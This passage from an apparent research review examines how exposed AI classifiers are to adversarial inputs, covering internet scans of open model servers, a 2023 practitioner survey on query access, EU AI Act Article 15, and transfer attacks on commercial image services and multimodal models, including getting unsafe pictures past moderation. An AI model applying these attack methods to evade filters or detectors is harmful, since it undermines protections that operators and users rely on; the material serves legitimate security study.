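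A match doesn't guarantee a working model. Hou and colleagues tested 384 of the Ollama services, and 57% responded to requests for text. If the sample is representative, about 89,000 Ollama services would have responded. For Open WebUI, a chat interface, only 2 of 381 sampled services responded to any request. The total also includes 24,531 copies of Jupyter Notebook, a general programming tool that may have no model behind it. 6,206 of the services shared one web domain and two network addresses, so there must be far fewer separate operators than services.

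SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026 with the scanning company Censys, reports a cumulative total of 175,108 Ollama hosts over 293 days, not the number open at any one time. 36% of the hosts appeared in the scans only once, and a persistent core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the activity. It isn't clear how many owners meant to offer a public service. SentinelLABS describes Ollama as closed to other machines until someone changes a setting, while Hou and colleagues describe it as open by default.

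In the most recent count, from mid-2026, Censys (2026) found over 294,000 network addresses exposing one of 43 AI tools, up from about 183,000 in October 2025. The increase is fairly clear, but the total depends heavily on method. Censys' *Ollama Drama*, a separate investigation, identified only 10,600 Ollama instances with high confidence. More than a quarter of the instances it found were not on the program's default port, the numbered address where Hou and colleagues looked for Ollama. The same method may therefore count too many servers and also miss some.

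These scans show that a great many models accept inputs from strangers, but they provide little evidence about classifiers whose outputs matter to anyone. A language model on a student's computer can classify text, but an attacker who makes it misclassify something gains nothing unless someone acts on the answer. SentinelLABS is more concerned about strangers using the machines to write spam at the owner's expense, or getting models with access to other software to run commands, and neither requires a misclassification.

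The scans also miss most of the exposed classifiers described above. Neither a spam filter nor a car park camera shows up as an AI tool on a network port. The server counts therefore can't be used as an upper or lower limit on the number of exposed classifiers.

### Shares of papers

Shahriar and colleagues found 77 papers on threats to AI agents that state what access the attacker has. Of these, 51.9% assume that the attacker can query the system, and another 27.3% assume no access to the model. Together these make up nearly four-fifths of the papers, but this figure doesn't measure how many agents are open to outsiders.

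The percentages are decent evidence about which attackers researchers study, but they can't be converted into a share of deployed systems because they count papers. Ten teams that attack the same popular assistant add ten papers but only one system, and an agent that nobody can reach from outside may never appear in a paper. Shahriar and colleagues also note that researchers choose these settings partly for convenience, since such studies need neither the model's weights nor a training set-up.

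### Access in official frameworks

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, lists several ways to gain access to a model. An attacker can use its prediction interface, use a product or service that contains it, alter the physical environment from which it collects data, or obtain the model itself. The first three are input channels. Obtaining the model lets the attacker study it and run unlimited private tests, but, as with the charging model, it does not let them submit inputs to anyone else's copy.

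The 2025 NIST taxonomy starts from the attacker's capabilities instead. It separates input control from query access, which suits the intrusion detector well because the intruder has input control but no query access. Neither framework includes a count of how many systems grant each kind of access.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the technical measures must address inputs designed to make a model err, and the article names adversarial examples and model evasion. The requirement does not depend on whether strangers can submit inputs, although exposure would presumably affect which measures are appropriate. The word "unauthorised" is also hard to apply to customers, since someone who registers for a service and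 uploads an altered photograph has permission to upload photographs but not to deceive the system.

The duty doesn't apply yet. The law firm Cooley (2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed fields such as biometrics, employment, education and migration, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems embedded in regulated products.

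Even then, Article 15 will leave out many exposed classifiers. The list of stand-alone uses doesn't include ordinary spam filters or malware scanners. Its credit scoring entry exempts systems that detect financial fraud, and its remote biometric identification entry excludes checks that only confirm that people are who they say they are. A company can therefore run a filter that takes messages from millions of strangers with no duty under Article 15 to make it resist adversarial examples.

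## A survey of 271 practitioners: how many systems take outsiders' inputs

The people who build a system usually know whether outsiders can send it anything, which is hard to learn by scanning the internet or counting apps, so Grosse, Bieringer, Besold and Alahi surveyed them. The researchers posted a first version of their results in November 2023 and presented a revised one at USENIX Security, an academic computer security conference, in August 2024. Their survey is the main direct measurement of premise 2, and no later survey appears to have repeated it.

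In an earlier survey of 139 practitioners, some had reported evasion in practice, but nobody knew how many systems gave attackers the opportunity. Grosse and colleagues also suspected that academic researchers assume attackers have more access than they really get. They compared the assumptions behind six kinds of attack, including evasion, poisoning and backdoors, with practitioners' descriptions of their own systems.

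### The participants

Grosse and colleagues sought participants from 21 April to 6 July 2023, with an extra week for latecomers. They began with personal contacts, advertised on Twitter and LinkedIn, recruited in Slack groups for machine-learning practitioners, and wrote to potential participants directly. They did not pay participants. Anyone who currently worked with AI could take part, unless they said they worked only with a product such as ChatGPT.

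Of the 271 participants, 201 answered every question. Nearly three-quarters had worked with AI for at least two years. About a third (34%) came from companies with fewer than 50 employees and 28.4% from companies with more than 1,000. Healthcare accounted for 15.5% of participants' companies, cybersecurity for 13.7% and the car industry for 9.2%.

Only 51.7% had models in production. Another 17.7% were getting models into production, 11.3% were starting development, and 7% were still evaluating possible uses.

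Participants who worked on several projects had to pick one to answer about, "for example your favorite". The results are therefore shares of the projects practitioners chose, not of deployed systems. Two colleagues could have described the same system, and each answer counts equally whether the system is a prototype with no users or has a hundred million.

### The access questions

The anonymous questionnaire asked about access in two ways. First, participants rated the training data, the model's parameters, the test data and the model's outputs as "accessible to 3rd party", "under access control" or "not accessible at all". In the preprint, "3rd party" means anyone, and "access control" means that particular parties, such as clients or business partners, may have access.

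Later questions asked for numbers, and educated guesses were enough. One asked how many outputs a third party could observe. Another asked how many a third party could query "during the entire time the model is available". Both offered the same options:

- fewer than 10
- 10 to 100
- 100 to 1,000
- 1,000 to 100,000
- 100,000 to 100 million
- more than 100 million
- unconstrained

In the conference version, Grosse and colleagues used the first set of questions to determine who could access the training data and parameters, and the second set to determine who could submit queries and see outputs. In the preprint, they used the first set for all four kinds of access, and the results were very different.

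The survey had no question about whether a system was a classifier, and it also covered models that predict a number, find objects in a picture or choose actions for a machine. Its results therefore describe AI systems in general, and classifiers might be more or less open to outsiders' inputs than the rest.

### What they reported

The most common arrangement, reported by 32.8% of participants, let outsiders submit queries and see the outputs but kept the training data and parameters private. Another 25.1% gave outsiders no access, and 7.4% let them submit queries but not see the outputs. Smaller groups gave access to everything except the parameters (2.6%), everything except the training data (1.8%), or everything (1.8%). A quarter of participants left at least one of the four questions unanswered.

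Grosse and colleagues concluded that white-box evasion was possible for 4.1% of participants' systems and black-box evasion for 34.6%. They call the 4.1% "vulnerable", but "exposed" would be more accurate because the survey measured access and did not test any models. The 4.1% may also understate what attackers can learn, because 48.1% of participants adapted models that someone else had trained, and an outsider may be able to obtain the original.

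The query budgets give the most direct answer to whether an outsider can submit at least one input:

| Queries open to a third party | Share of all participants | Share of those who answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | 45% |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 19% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 6% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 9% |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 1% |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | 19% |
| No reply | 19.1% | – |

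Adding the five rows between "none" and "no reply" gives

15.5 + 4.8 + 7.4 + 1.1 + 15.6 = 44.4%.

About 120 of the 271 participants (44.4%) said that an outsider could submit at least one query. But this percentage counts everyone who skipped the question as if their system were closed. Among the 80.9% who answered, the share is about 55% (44.4 / 80.9).

The second figure is the better estimate if the people who skipped the question resemble those who answered it, but they may not. The true share for the sample could be anywhere from 44.4%, if all the systems of those who skipped it were closed, to 63.5%, if all were open.

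Grosse and colleagues estimate in their conclusion that a black-box attack with fewer than 100 queries could target 28.8–44.4% of the models in the sample. The lower figure counts only systems that allow at least 100 queries. The upper figure adds systems that allow fewer, since an attack that needs 60 queries will work on a system that allows 80 but not on one that allows 20. All of these systems are exposed to an attack that only requires submitting the adversarial input itself.

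Budgets tended to be either very low or very high. Few participants reported limits between 100 and 100,000, the range that most of the published attacks Grosse and colleagues compared them with would need. The researchers found no statistically significant relationship between the budget and characteristics such as company size, security knowledge or how far a company had got with AI. They suggest that the business model, the application or the industry may matter more. That seems plausible, since a company that sells image labelling has to accept customers' images however much its engineers know about adversarial examples.

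### Three figures for the same share

The conference version implies three different answers to how many systems outsiders can query. The query budgets give 44.4%, the text gives 39.5%, and adding up the access patterns that include queries gives

32.8 + 7.4 + 2.6 + 1.8 + 1.8 = 46.4%.

The highest figure may come from a mix-up between inputs and outputs. According to the text, outputs were open more often than inputs (49.1% compared with 39.5%), and in about 10% of cases outsiders could see outputs but not submit queries. The table of access patterns instead lists a 7.4% group that opened queries but not outputs, and lists no group that opened outputs alone. If the table's two columns are swapped, the 7.4% drops out of the sum, leaving 39.0%, close to the 39.5% in the text.

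There is some further evidence for a swap. In one passage, the paper reverses the numbers of the questions about queries and outputs. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues also write, on the slides for their conference talk, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in AI Security* (2024), that output is often available when input is not. This doesn't prove that the table is wrong, but it makes the 7.4% an unreliable estimate of how many systems accept inputs without giving answers. The figure may instead be the share of systems whose answers outsiders can see but whose inputs they can't choose.

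The 44.4% could reflect the same confusion. Elsewhere the paper reports that almost the same share of participants, 44.5%, gave the public access to outputs. If the budget table really shows how many outputs outsiders can observe, the text's 39.5% would be the better figure for queries. The text also reports that outsiders could not query 48.1% of models, so 39.5% would be about 45% of those who answered, not 55%. But the match may be a coincidence, and the paper does label the table as showing queries.

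### Zero queries or fewer than ten

An evasion attack needs one input, so whether a system accepts any inputs from outsiders matters more than how many it accepts. The printed questionnaire doesn't capture this distinction because its lowest option is "<10". A participant whose system accepted nothing from outsiders would have had to tick the same box as one whose system accepted nine inputs.

Grosse and colleagues nevertheless report a category of zero queries, which their slides label "None". The online form may have differed from the printed one, or they may have counted answers of "fewer than 10" as zero.

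A passage on model stealing supports the second explanation. It breaks the budgets down by the size of the model's input, and the three most common combinations all involve "less than 10 queries". They account for 10.7%, 9.3% and 6.3% of participants, or 26.3% in total. The "under 100" row contains only 15.5%, so at least some of these people must be in the "none" row, and probably all of them are. This is an inference from the printed form and the published percentages, and Grosse and colleagues don't address the point.

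Most people who ticked the lowest box, "fewer than 10", presumably meant none, because the form had no option for zero and few companies would release a system that outsiders could use only nine times in total. But the question doesn't make clear whether the limit applies to each outsider or to all of them together. Someone who runs an identity check that allows three attempts per applicant might well tick "fewer than 10", even if thousands of applicants submit photographs.

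Any such answers would make the true share higher than reported. If a tenth of the people in the "none" row had systems like this, the exposed share would rise from 44% to 48% of all participants, or from 55% to 59% of those who answered. If half of them did, the share would be 63% of all participants, or 77% of those who answered. The second case seems unlikely, but the published results don't rule it out.

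### Strangers, clients and "test data"

The results depend heavily on which survey question is used. In the preprint, Grosse and colleagues used the three-option question about test data. Of the participants, 5.1% said third parties could access this data, 23.2% said it was under access control, and 45% said it was not accessible at all. Grosse and colleagues counted black-box evasion as possible only if outputs were open too, which left 4.1% of cases. The conference version reports 34.6% for the same 271 people.

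The 5.1% figure is probably far below the share of systems that take outsiders' inputs. The printed question contains only the words "Test data", which many practitioners would take to mean their evaluation data, not the live inputs that Grosse and colleagues had in mind. A company can keep its evaluation data secret and still let anyone upload a picture to its website.

The question about the number of queries has a different problem because it offers no option for access control. If a participant's clients could submit a million queries but the system was closed to everyone else, the participant had to decide whether clients counted as third parties.

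The answers about outputs suggest that many participants counted clients as third parties. "Model outputs" is a much clearer phrase than "test data", so the two ways of asking should give similar results. But when "under access control" was also an option, 35.4% of participants chose it and only 19.2% said that outputs were accessible to third parties. In the question about numbers, 49.1% said they made outputs available to third parties. At least 29.9 percentage points of that 49.1% must come from people who had not ticked "accessible to 3rd party". The simplest explanation is that many of them were thinking of clients or partners, and they probably did the same when asked about queries.

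If so, 44.4% is too high for systems that a complete stranger can query. The preprint contains figures for a stricter estimate. Among models that it calls publicly accessible, the most common budgets were:

- unlimited (8.9% of participants)
- 10 to 100 queries (4.1%)
- 100 to 1,000 (1.8%)
- 100,000 to 100 million (1.8%)

"Publicly accessible" probably refers to the outputs here. It can't refer to the parameters, because only 7.7% of participants had made those public. On that reading, about 17% of participants had a system that anyone could query at least ten times. These figures are rough, since the last item on the list is larger than the 1.1% of all participants whom the same preprint puts above 100,000 queries.

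Some clients may also be attackers, but the survey groups services that anyone can join with those that vet their customers, so its results can't show how many access-controlled systems are in practice open to anyone.

### Inputs that return no answer

Clients raise the reported share. Systems such as spam filters and intrusion detectors lower it, because they take strangers' inputs but usually return no answer. The question about numbers is how many outputs a third party can query, so the people who build these systems could truthfully answer "none", and their systems would be counted as closed.

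In the preprint, six participants (about 2.2%) said that their test data was not accessible but that more than 75% of it came from public sources such as the internet. If they meant live inputs, outsiders had another such channel, since they could reach the models by publishing data for the participants to collect. But the participants may only have meant that they evaluated their models on public datasets.

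The survey's results depend on what practitioners reported about the channels they knew of, and Grosse and colleagues write that real-world threat levels may be higher. A developer might not realise that some of the model's input comes from outside the company, or might not think of a supplier as a third party.

Both versions of the paper also suggest that an "indeed small attack surface" may explain why practitioners worry little about attacks on AI. This explanation fits the preprint's 5.1% much better than the later version's 44.4%. It may still hold for some of the other attacks, such as backdoors, for which only 4.7% of participants reported the necessary access.

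### How the sample may affect the result

The 36% of participants who were still evaluating, developing or releasing models could report only the access they had planned or the access that existed at the time. A prototype might be closed now and open to the public next year, which would make the survey's figure too low for finished systems. Or it might have been intended for the public and then never released. Grosse and colleagues found no significant link between a company's progress with AI and the number of queries it allowed, so excluding these participants might not change the figure much. But they tested 56 relationships and set a strict threshold to avoid false positives, so they could easily have missed a modest link.

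The margin of error for the full sample is about 6 percentage points, which puts the 44.4% between roughly 38% and 50%. For the 55% figure, which counts only those who answered, the margin is closer to 7 points. Both margins assume a random sample, but this one came from personal contacts, online groups and volunteers. The participants resembled those of a larger survey in age, gender and education, but that doesn't show that their systems were equally open to outsiders' inputs.

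Cybersecurity workers may be overrepresented, since one of the Slack groups was for machine learning security. The effect of this is hard to guess, because they might build more malware detectors and spam filters, which have to process hostile inputs, or they might be more careful about granting access. The effect of geography is also unclear. The sample leans towards Europe, with 77.1% of participants' companies based there or in North America, and it includes only people who could answer in English. The sample is weak evidence about systems in China or India, but there is no obvious reason to expect those to be more closed.

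Grosse and colleagues excluded people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT because they wanted to reach people who worked directly with models or data. That made sense in early 2023, but it leaves a larger gap now that many companies build systems by writing instructions for a general-purpose model they have not trained or modified. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that 70% of the AI agents in its survey used off-the-shelf models in this way. A company that uses such a model to sort complaints is running a classifier on text from strangers, but its developer might not have qualified for the 2023 survey. The exclusion probably makes the 2023 survey's figure too low for today's systems, although many companies use the same models only for internal documents.

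The survey suggests that any stranger can query between a sixth and two-fifths of systems. This range is below 44.4% because that figure seems to include clients. A reasonable guess is that about half of systems have some input channel open to outsiders. The true share could well be higher, because the survey missed channels that return no answer and may have counted budgets of one to nine as zero. Neither estimate is precise enough to support a claim about a particular industry.

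### Later surveys

More recent surveys cover who uses AI systems, which is related to who can send them inputs but not the same. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) surveyed AI practitioners, 84% of whom lived in Europe. Of the systems in the survey, 30% were for the general public, 35% for use inside a client's organisation and 30% for use inside the participant's own. The figure for the general public falls in the middle of the range above for systems that any stranger can query, which is mildly reassuring. But the survey did not cover whose material the internal systems processed.

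*SoK: The Anatomy of Healthcare AI Security and Privacy Research* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024, since revised) addresses inputs more directly, but it reports opinions. In its survey, 106 US healthcare workers rated how feasible it would be for different people to alter the data that a healthcare AI system receives. Patients got the lowest average rating, 2.40, and cybercriminals the highest, 5.18. Healthcare practitioners got 4.58.

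The low rating for patients is a little surprising, because patients supply some of the data themselves, especially in remote consultations. Participants may have been thinking of hospital records, which a patient can't edit. A cybercriminal who breaks into a hospital's network can alter those records even if the hospital has no input channel open to outsiders. Also, most participants used healthcare systems rather than building them (only 0.9% were IT administrators), so they may not have known where a model's inputs came from.

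The survey by Pan and colleagues comes closest to a current picture, though it covers agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, rather than classifiers. They collected responses from July to October 2025 and kept the 86 that described systems in production or in pilot use, which avoids one weakness of the 2023 survey. Of the 67 participants who identified their system's main users, 52% named their own organisation's employees, 40% external customers, and 8% other software.

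Caution may explain some of the difference between employees and customers. Teams told Pan and colleagues in interviews that they released agents internally first, because mistakes there do less damage and people can supervise more closely. If so, some of the 52% will open to customers later. Pan and colleagues recruited through their professional networks and events about AI agents, and they advise against treating their results as fixed estimates of prevalence.

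Even agents that only employees use may take input from outsiders. One team in the study had built an agent that helps clinicians prepare requests for insurance approval, and another had built one that helps sales staff with customer care. Both agents' users are employees, but some of the text the agents read probably comes from patients and customers. Anyone repeating the 2023 measurement would need to ask who writes the material that reaches the model, including people who never see its answers.

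## Whether an input prepared on another model works at the first attempt

Premise 3 is that an attacker who knows little about a model can still make an altered input work. This is hardest for an attacker who never sees the model's output, such as someone who sends a picture to a stranger's phone. This attacker can't correct a failure, so the input has to work the first time. The main option is a transfer attack, in which the attacker prepares the input on a substitute model.

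### How a transfer attack works

With images, the usual procedure is:

1. Get a substitute that does a similar job, normally by downloading one.
2. Run a white-box attack on the substitute: move every pixel slightly in the direction that favours the wrong answer, and repeat, often hundreds of times, within the limit on the total change.
3. Send the finished picture to the target.

The target plays no part until the last step.

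The malware detector from the first section shows how an input prepared on another model can fail. In that example, 1,000 moves worth 0.006 each took the file's score from 5 to −1. If the attacker has only a substitute model, whose weights have the same sign as the target's for 80% of the features, 800 of the moves lower the target's score and 200 raise it. The net drop is 600 × 0.006 = 3.6, which leaves the score at 1.4, and the detector still flags the file.

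In general, if the substitute agrees with the target on a share a of the features, the target's score moves by (2a − 1) times the amount it would move if they agreed on all of them. A substitute that agrees on half the features is therefore no more useful than random guessing.

Several substitutes can work better than one. Suppose the attacker has five, each wrong about its own random fifth of the features, and follows the majority for every feature. The majority is right about 94% of the time, so the score falls by 5.3 and the file passes. If all five are wrong about the same features, they work no better than one.

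Deep networks have no fixed list of signs to compare, but they resemble each other. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2024) argue in *S4ST* that well-trained models for the same kind of picture develop similar features because they learn from similar data. To measure the resemblance, they took 1,000 pictures and checked which 100 each model treated as most similar to a given one. A substitute and its targets had 42% of these neighbours in common, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

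A plain attack reduced this agreement to a 12% overlap on the altered pictures, barely above chance, which suggests that it was exploiting quirks of the substitute model. The attack made 14 other networks output the attacker's chosen category only 0.8% of the time on average.

To stop the attack from relying on those quirks, Liu and colleagues randomly shrink the picture, enlarge part of it, flip it or change its colours at each step before they calculate the direction of the alteration. An alteration that works only at one exact size soon stops helping, so the calculation tends to produce alterations that work on many versions of the picture. With the same single substitute, average success rose from 0.8% to 83.0%, and each picture took about 1.5 seconds on one graphics card. Changing the size helped more than any other single transformation. Liu and colleagues think this is because developers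 routinely train vision models on randomly resized pictures, so the models share a tolerance for changes in size.

Attackers can also average over several substitutes at each step, which helps for the same reason that the majority of five did better in the linear example. On seven vision transformers, whose design differs considerably from the original substitute's, this raised the success rate from 73.8% to 92.5%.

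These figures all measure targeted success, where the target outputs the category the attacker chose. Untargeted success is much easier because it requires only a wrong answer. In *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026), one attack averaged 14.1% targeted and 42.6% untargeted success on the same four open models. For a spammer facing a filter with only two categories, targeted and untargeted success are the same, since "legitimate" is the only wrong answer.

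### Tests on commercial image services

Companies such as Google and Amazon sell services that label pictures, and outsiders don't know the design or training data of the models behind them. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) ran the first large test of transfer attacks on such services. They combined different substitute models, training methods and attack algorithms in 180 ways and applied each combination to 200 photographs, producing 36,000 altered pictures for each of two tasks.

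Scoring the results was difficult because a service may return ten labels for one picture, and its vocabulary differs from the substitute's. Mao and colleagues therefore listed the acceptable labels for each category by hand and ignored labels below a confidence threshold. They counted an untargeted attack as successful if no acceptable label was left, and a targeted attack as successful if the substitute's wrong category appeared in the service's answer.

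Liu and colleagues later tested their own attack on three services. They altered 100 photographs towards each of five labels (street sign, goose, parachute, hippopotamus and cannon), so each service received 500 pictures.

| Service | Mao and colleagues, untargeted | Mao and colleagues, targeted | Liu and colleagues, targeted, one substitute | Liu and colleagues, targeted, several substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
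| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% | 55.0% | 86.0% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% | 87.0% | 96.0% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 3.8% | – | – |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 9.7% | – | – |
| Microsoft Azure | – | – | 66.8% | 93.0% |
| Average | 14.0% | 6.6% | 69.6% | 91.7% |

Attacks have clearly improved, but by less than it appears from the table. The 2022 figures are averages over many combinations, including poor ones, and Mao and colleagues present them as what an inexperienced attacker could expect. They also trained their substitute models for this task on only ten categories, with about 500 pictures each.

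The second task in the 2022 study, telling men from women in photographs of faces, was harder to attack. The average success rate ranged from 2.8% to 11.7%, depending on the service and on whether the attack made it mistake men for women or women for men.

One result from Mao and colleagues is a reason for caution about untargeted rates. They brightened or darkened each pixel at random by a tenth of the full range, and tried new random patterns until one fooled the substitute. These pictures, made without gradients, fooled Google's service 39.1% of the time and Baidu's 36.7%, higher rates than many of the proper attacks achieved. Noise that strong is easy to see, and some of the errors may be due only to poor picture quality. The measure also counts pictures that the service would have mislabelled without the noise.

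Liang and Xiao (2023), in *StyLess*, reported a much higher untargeted success rate of 85.2% on Google's service, using 1,000 photographs and one substitute model. An existing combination of methods reached 75.6% in the same test. However, Liang and Xiao used a generous criterion, counting an attack as successful if it changed the service's first label. A photograph whose first label changed from "dog" to "mammal" would presumably count, although both labels are correct.

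This problem affects targeted rates less, because noise rarely makes a classifier label a zebra as a parachute. But Liu and colleagues also counted near-equivalents of each target label as successes, and one of them, "snout" for hippopotamus on Google, could fit an unaltered photograph of a dog. None of the unaltered pictures they checked on Baidu's service received a target label, but they report no such check for Google or Azure.

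A targeted attack counted as a success in this test if the wrong label appeared anywhere in the list, even if the right label was still there. If a website blocks every picture labelled "weapon", an attacker who gets the service to add "goose" still fails unless "weapon" also disappears. So 91.7% isn't the rate at which someone could get a forbidden picture past a filter.

### Multimodal models

Many companies now use multimodal models, which take pictures as well as text and answer in words, for jobs that once needed a dedicated image classifier. These models may be open to attack from outside despite their size and variety, because many use a pretrained vision encoder (the component that turns a picture into numbers for the language model), and encoders such as CLIP are free to download. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable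 Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, note that the models may inherit the encoders' weaknesses.

The attacker typically picks a source picture and a target picture, then alters the source until several open encoders represent it much like the target. The altered picture still looks like the source to a person, but if the attack works, the commercial model describes the target.

*One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the best recent results, an average success rate of 77.1% on ten leading commercial models, including 77.2% on GPT-5.4 and 81.6% on Claude 4.6. The team made the pictures using three versions of CLIP as substitutes, without querying the targets. Two earlier methods with the same substitutes averaged 36.2% and 44.0%. Letting the models reason for longer did not reliably protect them and sometimes made the attack more effective.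 In October 2026 Jia and colleagues reported that their method also consistently beat earlier transfer attacks on commercial models.

There is no clear sign that newer models resist these attacks better. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found small GPT-5 models more robust than small GPT-4.1 models. But in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026), the success rate was 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on its successor, Claude 4.7.

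These percentages depend heavily on how researchers score a description. The usual method compares the model's description of the altered picture with a description of the target picture, and counts a success if their similarity exceeds a threshold. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports that its own attack succeeded on commercial models only 3.3–15.0% of the time at a strict threshold of 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match. An older attack, M-Attack, succeeded 0.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 at this threshold, compared with 29.1% in the test by Nie and colleagues. The two tests may differ in other ways, but a roughly hundredfold gap is hard to explain without the difference in scoring.

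Neither standard quite suits a classifier, because a description can miss the strict threshold and still put the picture in the wrong category, or pass the looser one because it mentions a few of the target's details. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by asking four multimodal models, including Gemini 1.5 Flash, to choose the best label for each altered picture from six options, which included the correct label and the attacker's. The models chose the attacker's label 58.2% of the time when the pictures were prepared on one substitute model, and 83.8% when they were prepared on several. Only one model was checked on unaltered pictures, and it never chose the attacker's label. These models are older than the ones in the 2026 tests, but the result is probably the best guide to what happens when a company uses a multimodal model to sort pictures into categories. Nie and colleagues also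 got unsafe pictures past content moderation, which is even closer to something an attacker would want.

### When the substitute does not match the target

One objection to these results is that researchers often pick substitutes that suit the target. Liu and colleagues reached 83.0% on 14 public networks that sort pictures into the same categories as the substitute. The review of 164 attacks found that most tests of attacks without queries assume closely matching data.

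Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, tested what happens when the attacker guesses wrong about the target model. DUMB stands for dataset sources, model architecture and balance, meaning how many training examples each category has. The attacker's model can match the target or differ from it on each of the three, which gives eight cases. The researchers collected pictures from both Bing and Google for three two-way tasks (bikes or motorbikes, cats or dogs, men or women). For each task and source, they trained three network designs at four levels of balance, 72 models in all.

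Each model served as a substitute in tests against every model for the same task. Seven calculated attacks and six simple edits, such as blurring the picture or covering part of it with a black square, brought the number of tests to nearly 13,000.

The design of the network mattered most. On the task of telling men from women, the best attack succeeded almost every time in four of the eight cases. When the designs differed, the attacks did far worse and often hardly worked. Different data was less of an obstacle, since attacks between networks of the same design still did comparatively well when the pictures came from different search engines. However, the two sets of pictures differed only mildly, because the same team gathered and cleaned both. A bank's private records would presumably differ much more from anything an outsider could collect.

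Simple edits beat calculated attacks in 261 of 1,008 comparisons, mostly where the substitute and target models had different designs. An attacker whose substitute is a poor match for the target might therefore do as well by putting a black square on the image, at least if the image still serves its purpose with part of it covered.

On balance, the results favour the attacker. Alecci and colleagues found that when only 20% of a target's training examples came from one category, pictures from that category were easy to pass off as the common one, while the reverse was very hard. Malware detectors and hate speech filters are often trained on few malicious examples and many harmless ones, and attackers want malicious inputs to pass as harmless, which is the easy direction. They tested only photographs of everyday subjects, so it is uncertain how far this applies to files and messages.

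The finding about design holds less strongly for newer attacks. Alecci and colleagues used fairly old networks and attacks, whereas a newer attack by Liu and colleagues, using a single substitute, succeeded 73.8% of the time against networks from a different family of designs. A mismatch still lowers the success rate, since the same attack succeeded 92.3% of the time against networks closer to the substitute's design.

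Training the target on adversarial examples can be a bigger obstacle. When Liu and colleagues used several substitutes to attack a network trained this way, targeted attacks succeeded only 4.5% of the time on the most resistant version. Untargeted attacks still succeeded 36.3% of the time, so this defence protects much better against an attacker who needs a particular answer than against one who needs any error.

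The commercial tests partly answer the objection about data, because the researchers didn't know what the services had trained on. But any general-purpose model learns to recognize geese and parachutes from public photographs, so a free, downloadable model is a good substitute. Liu and colleagues warn that their method works less well on face recognition, where both the pictures and the learning task are different. An outsider may find no suitable substitute for a fraud or intrusion detector. The case for premise 3 without feedback is therefore strong for general image models and fairly weak for classifiers that companies train on private data.

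### Compression and resizing

An altered picture may also change on its way to the model. Websites and messaging apps compress pictures to save space, usually in the JPEG format, which discards fine detail. An adversarial change consists largely of fine detail, so compression might remove it.

The evidence suggests that an input prepared on another model usually doesn't work at the first attempt. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (August 2026), Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer studied three detectors of AI-made pictures. These detectors run a picture through an autoencoder, the part of an image generator that compresses a picture and rebuilds it. They classify the picture as AI-made if the rebuilt copy is very close to the original. The attack alters an AI-made picture so that the autoencoder rebuilds it badly.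 Many autoencoders are public, so the attacker can do this without querying the detector or knowing which of the three the operator uses.

The researchers measured how often a detector ranked a random AI-made picture as more suspicious than a random real one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Changes of 3/255 or 4/255 per pixel, a little over 1% of the brightness range, were generally enough to lower the detectors' scores to 0.5 or below.

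The pictures were then blurred and compressed as JPEGs. Light compression, at quality 90 out of 100, helped the detectors slightly because it damaged the alteration. Heavier compression made the detectors worse because it also made unaltered AI-made pictures harder to tell from real ones. An operator therefore can't defeat the attack simply by increasing the compression.

The study used 300 AI-made and 100 real pictures and simulated the compression instead of uploading anything to a real website. It resized the pictures before the attack, so it doesn't show what happens when a website resizes an altered picture on upload. Its ranking measure doesn't show how many altered pictures would pass at the threshold an operator sets.

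Liu and colleagues found similar resistance to compression in ordinary image classifiers. Their alterations kept working even at levels of compression that badly reduced the targets' accuracy on unaltered pictures. Resizing probably doesn't hinder their attack much either, because the attack varies the picture's size while preparing the alteration. The results on commercial services include the effects of any processing those services do before running the model. They don't cover pictures that a messaging app has already shrunk and compressed, but an attacker could check that route by sending the picture through the app to a second account and testing what comes out.

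### What an average means for a single try

Published success rates are averages over many pictures, but an attacker may need to get one particular photograph past one particular system. A rate of 70% is a good forecast for that attempt only if the photograph, the attacker's goal and the system resemble those in the test.

An input prepared on another model may fail at the first attempt, and an average success rate can hide wide variation between target labels. In the commercial tests, Liu and colleagues also tried a rival method, which averaged 51.0% on Google's service. It produced "goose" for 68 of 100 pictures but "street sign" for only 2. An attacker who needed "street sign" and trusted the average would have greatly overestimated the chance of success.

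The choice of substitute model also affects whether the attack works. In *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026), which attacked models that match pictures with captions, the same method's average success rate ranged from 47.5% to 71.1% depending on the substitute. Researchers can compare substitutes by testing them against the targets, but an attacker without feedback has to choose one without knowing how well it will work.

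The attacker can still use the substitute to estimate in private what is likely to transfer. Liu and colleagues could predict fairly well which attack methods would transfer by testing them on resized and rotated pictures with the substitute alone. Mao and colleagues found that altered pictures were more likely to fool the services if the substitute had put the wrong category far ahead of the runner-up. Pictures that the substitute got wrong even before the attack also transferred better. So an attacker who can choose among many pictures, such as a scammer who needs any advertisement to get through, can expect to do better than average, though someone who has to use a photograph of their own face can't choose in this way.

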